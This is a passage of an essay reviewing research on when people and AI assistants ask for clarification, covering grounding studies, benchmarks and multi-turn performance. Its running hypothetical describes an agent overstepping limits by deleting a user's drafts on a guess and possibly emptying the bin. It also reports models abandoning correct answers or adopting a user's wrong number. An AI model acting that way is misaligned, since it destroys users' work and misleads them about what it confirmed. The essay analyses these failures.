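Survey interviewers often have to read each question exactly as written and leave the respondent to decide what it means, so that everyone gets the same question. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested this rule in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997). Respondents answered government survey questions about fictional people, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Some interviewers had to follow the rule strictly, and others could explain what the questions meant.

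When the fictional case clearly fitted the question, respondents in both groups were almost always right. The groups differed on cases that depended on the survey's official definition, such as whether a floor lamp counts as household furniture. On these, respondents were right 28% of the time under the strict rule and 87% when interviewers could explain. The interviews that allowed explanations took more than three times as long.

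Accuracy improved both when respondents asked for help and when interviewers offered it without being asked. Offering help matters because "furniture" is such an ordinary word that a respondent may see no reason to ask about it. The interviewer knew the official definition and could anticipate the misunderstanding. An assistant that has read the firm's rule on drafts would be in a similar position with a user who had never heard of the rule.

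International aviation rules require pilots to read back the safety-related parts of a controller's instructions, including altitudes and permission to land or cross a runway. The controller must listen and correct any mistake. Many hospitals similarly require staff who take orders or urgent test results by telephone to write them down and read them back.

Read-back mainly protects against mishearing, for example of a runway number. Like the repeated "vast meadow", it can't show that two people mean the same thing. A nurse can repeat a dose perfectly even when the doctor has named the wrong drug.

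Galantucci and Roberts also use the example of landing a plane, which requires strict protocols. In their view, the need for these protocols suggests that conveying information exactly takes a lot of effort and isn't what people naturally do in conversation.

### What separates these settings

The settings differ most in what a wrong guess would do, and in whether anyone would see it in time.

| Setting | Likely result of a wrong guess | Who would notice, and when | What people do |
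|---|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Some rework | The architect, almost immediately | Act, then ask "like that?" |
| Giving directions on the simulated campus | A detour | The user, at the next landmark | Test the guess with another question |
| Answering a survey | A false answer in the data | Probably nobody | Explain the terms, if the rules allow it |
| Instructing a pilot | Possibly a collision | Perhaps nobody until it is too late | Read the instruction back |

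The settings also differ in how much a listener can work out without asking. A builder can often interpret a vague instruction by looking at the blocks already in place, and an operator can use the map. A survey respondent has no such help with the official meaning of "furniture", and a pilot can't safely infer an altitude from what would be reasonable. Both need information that the other person has and that common sense can't replace.

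The amount of danger doesn't fully explain how often people ask. A wrong answer about a floor lamp hurts nobody, but explaining the question still made a large difference, because the mistake would otherwise have stayed in the data. High stakes alone also don't seem to make people check reliably, since aviation and hospitals need rules about checking.

One request can include work of both kinds. If the agent sorts the user's files into subfolders while she has the folder open, it is in much the same position as the Minecraft builder. She can see the first subfolder appear and say "not by date", and the agent can move the files back. If it deletes drafts while she is in a meeting, she has no such chance to stop it.

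## How often language-model assistants ask, and why they guess

People let many unclear remarks pass, so an assistant that seldom asks may not behave very differently. A fair test compares a person and a model at the same point in the same conversation. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues made this comparison in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023, published at a conference in 2024), using models that companies have since replaced.

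The researchers took 100 written conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, one-to-one English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate money. In each conversation, the supporter, teacher or persuader is the expert. For each of the expert's messages, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation, told it to write the next message as the expert, and compared the result with what the expert had written.

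They looked for three grounding acts:

- **Clarification** checks what the other person meant. A student says she leads her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?"
- **Follow-up** asks for more about something the expert has understood. Someone says her friends are upset that she is leaving for a new job, and the supporter asks if she is happy about it.
- **Acknowledgement** is a message that does nothing except show understanding, such as "I see."

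One can tell the two kinds of question apart by putting "OK" in front. "OK. Are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, but "OK. Do you mean a head girl?" sounds odd, so the second is probably a clarification question.

GPT-3.5 generated a reply in the teacher's place that congratulated the student and described leading a class as a big responsibility. That description fits almost any position, so she couldn't tell from the reply whether the model had identified hers.

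### What the 77.5% figure measures

The base rate is the share of an expert's messages that contain a given act. The first figure in each cell is for the human experts and the second is for GPT-3.5.

| Conversations | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9%, 10.8% | 12.9%, 1.1% | 3.1%, 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0%, 11.6% | 16.6%, 5.7% | 3.8%, 0.6% |
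| Persuasion | 8.2%, 1.7% | 6.1%, 1.8% | 0.3%, 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model was on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts to produce a grounding act. This equals the average of the reductions they give for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarifications (84.8%). The figure is a rough summary, because averaging the reductions in the table gives only about 48% for follow-ups and 76% for acknowledgements, and in the English lessons the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did.

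The figure is also a poor measure of how often a model checks what someone meant. One of the researchers read 160 places where the human supporter used a grounding act and the model didn't. Only about 17% involved a missing clarification, while the largest group, 44%, involved missing acknowledgements that showed empathy. The counting method probably widened the gap in acknowledgements, because it didn't credit a model that wrote "I understand" and then gave three paragraphs of advice.

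Base rates also ignore timing. A model that asked a question after every message would have a very high rate and be exhausting to talk to. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two parties make the same choices beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of turns on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a teacher and a model each ask a question on 10 turns out of 100. If they chose their turns at random, they would agree on about 82, mostly because neither usually asks. If four of the turns they choose are the same, they agree on 88, and kappa is 0.06 divided by 0.18, or about 0.33. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

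GPT-3.5's average agreement with the experts was about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and 0.002 for clarifications. People don't agree closely with each other either, with an average kappa of about 0.375 on the emotional-support chats. So there is often more than one reasonable place to ask, and a model that asks where the experts didn't isn't necessarily wrong.

### Users and assistants in real chats

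Role-play as a therapist is quite different from ordinary use of an assistant. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of real use from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot, and Bing Chat, a commercial service with millions of users. OpenAI's models wrote the assistant's side of both, so the results may not hold for other companies' assistants. The paper also uses MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled the grounding acts.

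The real chatbots clarified about as often as humans in the same role. They did so in 2% of their turns, as did the people playing assistants in MultiWOZ. The chatbots' users clarified in 6% of their turns, compared with 3% for MultiWOZ users, perhaps because they had more to clear up. The claim that assistants clarify a third as often as people comes from comparing the chatbots with their own users.

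Neither comparison is very firm. The people in MultiWOZ had different tasks, and the 2% figures depend on a labelling model that the researchers could check against only seven examples of clarification.

The difference is much larger for overresponse, the researchers' term for a reply that gives more than the other person reasonably asked for. It occurred in 45% of the chatbots' turns, compared with 5% of the human assistants'. In their example, a user asks for a story and gets both the story and a plan for writing one. The assistant could have asked which she wanted, but instead it leaves her to find the part she needs. Supplying both works only for text, because an agent can't both archive the drafts and delete them.

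The chatbots also acknowledged too often, whereas GPT-3.5 had acknowledged too rarely in the earlier comparison. This is probably partly because Shaikh and colleagues now counted openings such as "I can help you write a story", which repeat the request before answering it, as acknowledgments. Like the repeated "vast meadow", such openings can mislead the user into thinking the assistant has understood her.

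### A benchmark for asking at the right moment

RIFTS, a benchmark that tests whether a model asks when it should, consists of 1,740 opening messages from the same WildChat logs. To choose them, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model, called a forecaster, to predict from a user's message what the user would do after the assistant replied. They kept the messages for which the forecaster was right and most confident. They reason that some requests are so incomplete that the user will have trouble whatever the assistant replies.

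| What the user is likely to do next | Example | Response that scores |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the reply | Asks for a short name for a technical blog | A follow-up question |
| Correct the assistant or rephrase | "I need to remove a heart" | A clarification request |
| Clarify something | "What causes tailbone pain?" | A clarification request |
| None of these | Asks how to convert one programming data type to another | Neither kind of question |

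Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23.2% on average, and the best scored 27.0%. Shaikh and colleagues note that random answers would score 33%. A model that never asks a question is a more revealing comparison. It would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 test messages call for no question. The seven models behaved almost the same way, and were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and 2% of the rest. One of them, o3-mini, works through a problem in writing before it answers, but scored only 25.3%.

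The researchers then used the forecaster to guide a model's replies. When it predicted trouble, they added an instruction to ask for clarification, and when it predicted that the user would build on the reply, they added an instruction to ask a follow-up question. This raised the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 24% to 54.5%.

That improvement may overstate how well the method works elsewhere. The forecaster that gave the advice was trained on different messages from the one that chose the test, but the researchers built both in the same way, so they probably make similar predictions about which messages cause trouble. On ordinary messages, the forecaster was only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.61 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. RIFTS also doesn't measure whether a question helped anyone, so it can't show whether an assistant should first question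 someone who asks about tailbone pain and may just want a list of causes.

### Models as builders

Madge and colleagues gave several models the Minecraft conversations up to a point where a human builder had asked a question or an architect had used an ambiguous phrase. They then checked whether the model asked anything.

| Model | Questions asked | Relevant questions about the 16 ambiguous phrases for things in the game |
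|---|---|---|
| Human builders | – | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

For example, when an architect asked for a tower on top of "the red end", Llama 3.3 asked which end of the row that was and gave two sets of coordinates. No human builder asked a question like this. But the models asked about missing task details less often than people did, and they never built something and then asked "like that?"

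These models asked questions far more often than the chatbots in the logs, mainly because their instructions required the builder to include a question if anything was unclear, and the required format had a space for one. The results therefore show that models can find relevant ambiguities when told to look, but still miss most of them.

Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models ask more often and more relevantly, but their evidence is mixed. They count the Llama 3 models as reasoning models, although the small one asked hardly more questions than Llama 2. The large one asked the most, but that may be due to its size. The comparison within Llama 2 is cleaner, but the example of reasoning they gave it ended with a clarification question about an ambiguous block, so the model may have copied the question as much as the reasoning.

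### Models as puzzle partners

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* follows a person and a model through a whole task. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has to build it from a set of 24 similar-looking pieces, and the two communicate by typing. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, which was the Helper for half of them and the Worker for the other half. In half the pairings, the Helper could also see what the Worker had built so far.

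The same four pieces came up in every puzzle, so a pair could settle on short names for them, as the students did with "the ice skater". People began to say things like "spiral in top left", but GPT-4.1 kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. The pairs didn't become more accurate over the four puzzles.

Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress. In earlier experiments, human pairs who lost such a view made up for it by describing and checking more. But when pairs with GPT-4.1 lost the view, the model asked for clarification less as the Worker, and people corrected it less as Helpers. Judging from the chat logs, people might have stopped trying because checking with the model didn't help. One Worker placed a piece and asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't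 see her progress and moved on to the next piece. It could have asked her to describe what she had built.

The contrast with human pairs is suggestive, but each combination of role and view had only ten people, and no human pairs did this task. The model also dates from 2025, although the benchmark appeared in February 2026.

### What agents did in 2026

*AM-Bench* tests five newer models: GLM-5.3 and two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. Each model attempted 48 computer tasks, both with the full request and with the goal, context or constraints left unclear. The study also paired every model with four harnesses. A harness is software that controls what a model reads and passes the model's commands to other programs.

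With three of the harnesses, agents built on 2026 models asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs where something was unclear. With the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. These rates can't be compared with the 2% from the chat logs to show a trend, because a long run counts as asking even if the agent asks only one question in it.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so *AM-Bench* estimates what the answers would have been worth. For each run, it calculates

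*J*₍clar₎ = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

where *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and *F* is how often the same model and harness succeeded at that task with the full request. A run without a question keeps its real result. A run with a question gets the result it would probably have had if the user had supplied everything that was missing. This is generous to the agents, since a real user might answer only part of the question.

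The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the request left out the goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% when it left out a constraint. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with the full request. If the runs with questions were otherwise typical, the gains therefore imply that agents asked in nearly 40% of runs when the goal was missing and about 4% when a constraint was missing.

The human builders also asked mostly about details they couldn't build without. An agent can hardly start work without a goal, but not knowing about the seven-year rule doesn't prevent it from deleting every draft in the folder.

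### Does preference training discourage questions?

One common explanation is that assistants learn to guess because developers reward replies that raters prefer. Shaikh and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Mistral 7B. They trained it first to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then with preference training, saving ten versions at each stage. They then put every saved version in the supporter's place in the emotional-support chats.

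The first stage of training had no measurable effect on how often the model agreed with human supporters about when to use grounding acts. During the second stage, agreement fell as training went on. The correlation between the amount of training and agreement (kappa) was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications. Some fall was likely anyway, because the researchers started the second stage from the version that agreed best with people, but that doesn't as easily explain why the decline continued through later versions.

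But agreement measures the timing of grounding acts, and their frequency changed differently. Between the two stages, follow-ups fell from 20% of messages to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifications rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference too small to mean much. In a second set of models, which other researchers had trained on comparisons made by people, preference training reduced the frequency of grounding acts by 7% or 12%, depending on the method, and reduced agreement by around 40%. Preference training therefore seems to have made these models worse at choosing when to ask, but only slightly less likely to ask.

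Preference training can't be the only reason assistants seldom ask for clarification. Before any preference training, Mistral did so in only 0.5% of its messages, compared with 3.1% for people. Only 12% of the example replies it had learned from included a question of any kind.

In the preference data, questions appeared less often in preferred replies (13.8%) than in rejected ones (18.4%). This count includes every sort of question, even a closing "Would you like to know more?", so it doesn't show that raters marked down useful clarification requests. Shaikh and colleagues suggest adding grounding acts to the training data, with more weight on them in settings such as tutoring and emotional support, but they didn't train a model to test this.

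### Rewards for one reply at a time

Raters who like good questions might still reward guessing, because they don't see the rest of the conversation. If a rater compares two replies to "clean up the shared folder", a clarifying question and a tidy list of files to delete, the list looks more helpful. The benefit of the question appears only later, when the user answers "archive them" and so keeps her drafts.

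Shaikh and colleagues argue that training on single replies contributes to the grounding gap, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. They varied how much preference training a model received, and replies were always judged one at a time. To test the explanation, researchers would have to reward each reply for how the conversation turns out and keep the rest of the training the same.

Training on simulated later turns, as in CollabLLM, comes closer to this. A program plays the user for the next few messages, so a question can earn credit for the better answer it leads to. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground* cites 2025 research by Wu and colleagues as showing that people and models collaborate better once developers have adapted the models to do more grounding. This doesn't by itself show that single-reply rewards caused the guessing, because extra practice at asking questions might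 have helped under either kind of reward. The method also depends on the simulated user behaving like a real one. If the simulated user always answers patiently and fully, the model may learn to ask more questions than real people will put up with.

### Do models notice that a request is unclear?

An assistant may also guess because it hasn't noticed that there is anything to ask about. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested noticing ambiguity separately from asking about it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. In one test the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous, and in another they had to answer it.

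Most of the models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When answering, however, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The answering test told the models to answer, which discourages questions. Many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success with the ambiguous ones came from overusing that label. If they had acted on those judgements, they would have asked people to clarify questions that were already clear. The models were also old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

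Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made their answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often. The passages also made them more likely to label a question as clear, whether or not it was. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that they could answer. An agent might make the same mistake after listing the files in the folder. Seeing which drafts are old could make the job look ready to start, even though the agent still wouldn't know what the user wants done with them.

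Better detection of when to ask may help. When the RIFTS forecaster decided for Llama when to ask, Llama's score more than doubled, so a model can ask at the right time if it is told when. In the earlier study, Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask when necessary but left it to judge when that was. Its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. Its clarifications rose from none to 1.2%, but they matched the human supporters' timing slightly less often than chance would predict.

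In these results, a sentence of instruction is enough to make models ask more, which suggests that poor detection isn't the main reason they ask so little. Poor detection does seem to be a large part of why, once instructed, they ask at the wrong moments. Su and Cardie attribute the low rate of asking to training that rewards answers, but they didn't train any models to test this.

### The software around the model

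The *AM-Bench* results suggest that the harness a model runs in also affects how often it asks, apart from how developers train the model. Average rates of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points. Most of the variation came from NullClaw, so this is close to a comparison of one unusual harness with three similar ones. The same five models asked two or three times as often in NullClaw as in the others, but the results don't show which of its features made the difference.

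A company could therefore make its agent ask more without retraining the model. That might be enough for the user whose request could mean sorting or deleting. It would do less for the user who hasn't mentioned the seven-year rule, because the agent can't tell from her request that a rule exists.

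## Correcting an assistant after a wrong guess

An assistant could reasonably guess often if users could easily correct its wrong guesses. People rely on this in conversation. The Minecraft builders placed blocks before they were sure because the architect would soon tell them if one was wrong. Abbaschian (2026) argues in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that misunderstanding has always been common but survivable because people correct it continuously, with little effort and largely automatically. The same reasoning would justify an assistant that drafts a letter on its best guess and waits for the user to object.

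This defence of guessing needs four things to be true:

- The user can see that the assistant guessed wrong.
- She tells it so.
- It changes what it got wrong and leaves the rest alone.
- She or the assistant can undo what it has done.

Abbaschian doubts that correction will stay so easy once AI systems pass messages between people. In his example, a head of state asks an assistant for a letter to the defence ministry without saying whether she wants the ministry to prepare or to act. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister takes the confident tone of its summary as a sign of urgency. Nobody along the way has a good chance to correct the mistake. The case is invented, so it can't show how often this happens, but it shows that correction depends on someone who knows what was meant seeing the message that misstates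 it.

### Seeing the mistake

Some wrong guesses are obvious from the output, while others go unnoticed, for example in a folder nobody has opened. An assistant that goes ahead with a guess can make a mistake easier to spot by mentioning its doubts. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, measured how often models mention doubts when a maths problem has no answer. In one problem, each of 16 rows has −6 crayons, and the model has to find the total.

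Researchers gave 2,600 unsolvable problems to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The appropriate response was to decline to give a definite answer. Phi-4 did this most often, but only 45% of the time. DeepSeek did so 18% of the time.

Many of the wrong replies still mentioned that something was odd about the problem, including about 70% of Claude's and 42% of Phi-4's. These shares are rough, because they come from a simple text classifier that was right only 75% of the time. A remark about negative crayons will probably make a user distrust the answer, but only if they read it instead of skipping to the final number. Similarly, an agent might record its doubts about "clean up" in a long work log but leave them out of the short message that the user reads.

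### Do users speak up?

A user who notices a mistake may still let it pass, and may be more likely to do so with a machine. Corti and Gillespie (2016) tested this in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* by having 108 adults talk for ten minutes with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. Some participants read its replies on a screen. Others sat opposite a woman who heard the replies through a hidden earpiece and spoke them aloud, so she seemed to be having an ordinary conversation. The researchers told some participants in each group beforehand that the words came from a chatbot.

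They then counted how often participants questioned something Cleverbot had said, for example by asking "What?" or "Do you want her name?" Knowing that the words came from a chatbot reduced the odds of a question by 41%, and reading them on a screen reduced the odds by 32%. If people would otherwise question one reply in five, a 41% cut in the odds means they question about one in eight. Both conditions apply to someone typing to an assistant, who reads the replies on a screen and knows that a machine wrote them.

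*Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) includes an extract in which a participant, who was reading from the screen, asked about a recent strike on the London Underground. Cleverbot replied with a remark about a celestial being that has the power of divine intervention but doesn't use it. The participant answered, "Fair enough."

Participants had little reason to ask Cleverbot what it meant. When they asked, it made a real attempt to clarify only about 22% of the time, whereas participants did so about 84% of the time when Cleverbot questioned them. But Cleverbot was the same program in every condition, so its poor answers don't explain why people questioned it less when they knew it was a chatbot. They may have expected less of it from the start.

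When Cleverbot asked participants to clarify something, though, neither the screen nor the warning made a statistically significant difference to whether they tried. There were only 210 such requests, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, users may be more willing to answer a machine's question than to raise a problem themselves.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about correcting an assistant. Participants were questioning Cleverbot's remarks, not telling it that it had misread theirs. They also had no task to complete, so they lost nothing by letting a strange reply pass. A user whose files are at risk has a much better reason to object, and today's assistants are far more likely than Cleverbot to respond sensibly to an objection.

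### When one correction follows another

In logs of real chats, users correct assistants, often more than once. Shaikh and colleagues looked for turns in which a user corrected the assistant, reworded an earlier request or started again. In WildChat, the chance of such a turn was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 if the previous user turn was also corrective. In the Bing Chat logs, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32.

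The researchers describe this as failures compounding, which could mean that one failure makes the next more likely, perhaps because the assistant holds on to its first misreading or the user becomes impatient and writes a worse second request. But the same pattern would appear if some conversations were harder than others. Suppose each user turn has a 5% chance of being corrective in 80% of conversations and a 40% chance in the other 20%. The overall chance is 12%. A corrective turn makes it likely that the conversation is one of the hard ones, so the chance that the next turn is also corrective is about 28%. That is close to the WildChat figure, even though corrections in this example have no effect on the next turn.

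Successful turns also clustered. In WildChat, the chance that a user would build on the assistant's reply rose from 0.32 to 0.47 if the user had just done so. This fits the idea that conversations differ in difficulty, but it doesn't rule out compounding. In either case, a correction is a sign that the user may soon need to make another, so a wrong guess often leads to more than one extra message.

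Some users give up on the conversation and open a new one. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request they had made within the previous 30 minutes. Some of these people may only have wanted a different version of a good answer. But when a restart follows a misunderstanding, the user has to repeat everything she and the assistant had already established.

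### Requests that arrive in pieces

Starting again may be sensible if the earlier conversation is part of the problem. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models perform when a request arrives in pieces. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each into short parts. Another model played the user and revealed at most one part per turn.

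In one of the problems, a boy called Jay is making snowballs, and the simulated user first asks how long it will be before he is ready for a snowball fight. In later turns, the user adds that Jay makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably answer three hours. Jay loses eight snowballs an hour, so he gains only 12, and the right answer is five hours. To reach it, the model has to give up an answer that was reasonable at the time.

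In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models performed on average 39% worse when instructions arrived in pieces over several messages than when they arrived in full in one message. The wording of the pieces explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their performance on the original instruction when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. If *S* is the set of scores from those runs, they define aptitude *A* and unreliability *U* as

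*A* = *P*₉₀(*S*)

*U* = *P*₉₀(*S*) − *P*₁₀(*S*)

where *P*₉₀ and *P*₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that scores 90 in its good runs and 40 in its bad ones has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 50. On average, aptitude fell by only 16% when instructions arrived in pieces, but unreliability rose by 112%. So the models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended much more on how a particular conversation happened to go. Reducing the randomness in how models choose words, which made them far more consistent on complete instructions, helped little here.

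The researchers trace the losses partly to early guessing. Models offered full solutions before they had the necessary information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their earlier answers. They also wrote long replies, which introduced more assumptions that they could confuse with what the user had said. And they gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so they could lose a detail the user had mentioned in between.

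Repeating what the user had said recovered only part of the lost performance. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four of the tasks with the original instruction and 59.1 when the instruction arrived in pieces. A final message that listed every piece again raised the average to 76.6, but the model averaged 90.9 when the same list opened a new conversation. The difference suggests that the model's earlier attempts were still hurting its performance, which is a good reason for a user to start again with one complete request.

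The simulated users never wandered off the subject and always eventually supplied everything the model needed, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse. But the simulation could also make the problem look worse than it is, because the simulated users mostly just added the next detail. A real user who saw "three hours" might say "No, you've forgotten that they melt", which would point the model directly to its mistake.

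### Later tests of the same problem

Later research has also found losses, though usually smaller ones. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions, each requiring several linked facts, into clues. They tested ten models, from GPT-4o-mini to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Answer quality fell by 17% when the models had to rely on their training alone. When a search system also gave them documents, quality fell by 11.7% if the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% if it searched with only the latest message.

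The smaller losses don't show that newer models have overcome the problem, because short factual answers are a different task from writing code and several of the ten models were old. But the results show that the software around a model can lose information too. If the user says "it was the sequel to that film", a search that uses only her latest message can't identify the film. With some of the search systems, repeating the earlier turns nearly closed the gap.

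*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation, because the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder. In the studies by Laban and colleagues and by Handa and Azad, only the delivery of the task changes.

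Training can reduce the drop in performance in multi-turn conversations. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewarded models for correct answers and for holding back when they couldn't yet answer. The trained models did much better than the untrained ones on every task. This suggests that answering too early causes some of the drop, but the training also rewarded accuracy, so the improvement doesn't all come from waiting.

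### Changing the right thing

When a user does object, a good listener has to change a wrong answer and keep a right one. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested both. Along with the unsolvable problems, they gave their five models 2,511 solvable ones, and they challenged every answer in three separate ways:

1. "Are you sure?"
2. "Are you sure that … is correct?", with the model's own answer filled in.
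3. "Shouldn't it be 36?"

They chose 36 because it was a plausible size for an answer but never the right one. The ranges below are for the solvable problems and cover all three challenges, except where a figure is marked as approximate or as a maximum.

| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
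| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely abandoned a right answer, but they also repeated most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also gave up many right answers. Because it had started with 95% of the solvable problems right, these figures imply that each challenge led it to abandon at least 700 right answers and correct fewer than 100 wrong ones. The exact loss is uncertain because an appendix gives an overall accuracy of 37% after the challenges, which is lower than the rates in the table allow.

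The label "second-guesser" in the paper's title fits Claude poorly on solvable problems, where it kept about 98% of its right answers. It had only about 50 wrong answers to correct there, so its correction rate is imprecise. The label fits better on unsolvable problems. When Claude had wrongly given a number for one of these, it often withdrew the number if the researchers asked one of the "Are you sure" questions, but only 13% of the time if they suggested 36. After that suggestion, it answered 36 in 1,127 cases. GPT-4o did not tend to adopt the suggestion.

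Accepting 36 is a mistake in a maths test, but accepting a user's answer is often reasonable in conversation. If a problem lacks a necessary detail, a user who proposes an answer may know that detail. A careful listener would ask where the 36 came from. If a model just adopts the number, the user may think it has confirmed her guess.

### Wrong sums and misread intentions

These challenges mainly test whether a model can find errors in its own work, because the problem contains everything it needs to check the answer. But an agent that misreads a request like "clean up the shared folder" could reread it many times without discovering that the user meant archiving, which it can learn only from her correction.

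The user also has an authority over her own meaning that she doesn't have over arithmetic, so a model should normally accept what she says she meant but resist her if she insists on a wrong sum. GPT-4o's persistence with wrong answers therefore doesn't show that it would go on deleting drafts after she had said "I don't mean delete them, I mean archive them." Unlike "Are you sure?", that third-position repair rejects one reading and supplies another.

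In a 2023 experiment cited by Lachenmaier and colleagues, Vevake Balaraman and colleagues found that GPT models often failed to properly use a user's correction in their next reply. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to test current assistants but weak evidence of how well they handle corrections.

The maths problems also can't test whether a model keeps the correct parts of its work when it fixes a mistake, because each problem has only one answer. Suppose an agent has sorted the user's files by client, as she wanted, but moved the old drafts to the wrong archive. When she points out the mistake, it should move the drafts and keep the sorting. An agent that gives up right answers too easily might undo the sorting as well. One that relies too heavily on its earlier attempts might copy the drafts to the right archive but leave the originals in the wrong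 one.

Vague objections are harder to handle because they may not be corrections. If the agent has archived everything correctly and the user asks "Are you sure?" because she is nervous about the audit, it should tell her what it moved and where. If it treats her question as a correction, it may put all the drafts back in the folder the night before the audit.

### A correction that comes too late

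Suppose instead that the agent deletes the drafts on Tuesday. On Friday the user opens the folder and writes, "No, I meant archive them." The agent replies that it took "clean up" to mean "delete", and that it will archive old drafts from now on. The agent now understands what the user meant, but the correction doesn't restore the deleted drafts.

Whether the user can recover the deleted drafts depends on things outside the conversation. If the firm's storage keeps deleted files for 30 days, she can still restore them on Friday. If the agent also emptied the bin to save space, she may not be able to. And if nobody needs the drafts until a dispute two years later, she could lose them even though they were recoverable for the first month. The seven-year rule makes this more likely, because a firm may keep old drafts for years without anyone looking at them.

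Other work may depend on the guess by then. The agent might have made an index of the folder for the auditors, and a colleague might have told them the index is complete. Restoring the drafts would leave the index wrong. The user could send the auditors a corrected version, but she couldn't undo any decision they had already based on the first one. Each further step adds something she has to find and correct, and she may not know about all of it.

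Starting a new chat doesn't help here the way it might with a muddled letter, because it clears the agent's earlier assumptions but leaves the folder as it is. The new session may not have a list of the files the old one deleted, unless the agent saved one where the new session can read it.

The agent could have guessed "delete" and still left time for a correction. If it had moved the drafts to a holding folder until after the audit and told the user where they were, her message on Friday would have been enough to save them.

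## Whether an assistant should ask first: the argument from human conversation

The agent could have prevented all this on Tuesday by asking the user what she meant before it touched a file. Research on human conversation seems to support the view that it should have:

1. People settle unclear points to a standard that depends on what is at stake.
2. This reduces the total work for the two of them.
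3. Assistants and their users face similar costs.
4. Assistants can tell when they are unsure, and can ask questions that help.
5. Therefore, assistants should ask where people would.

The first two premises restate the grounding criterion and least collaborative effort, and they share the weaknesses of those ideas. High stakes alone don't reliably make people check, and nobody has directly measured the total work a pair does.

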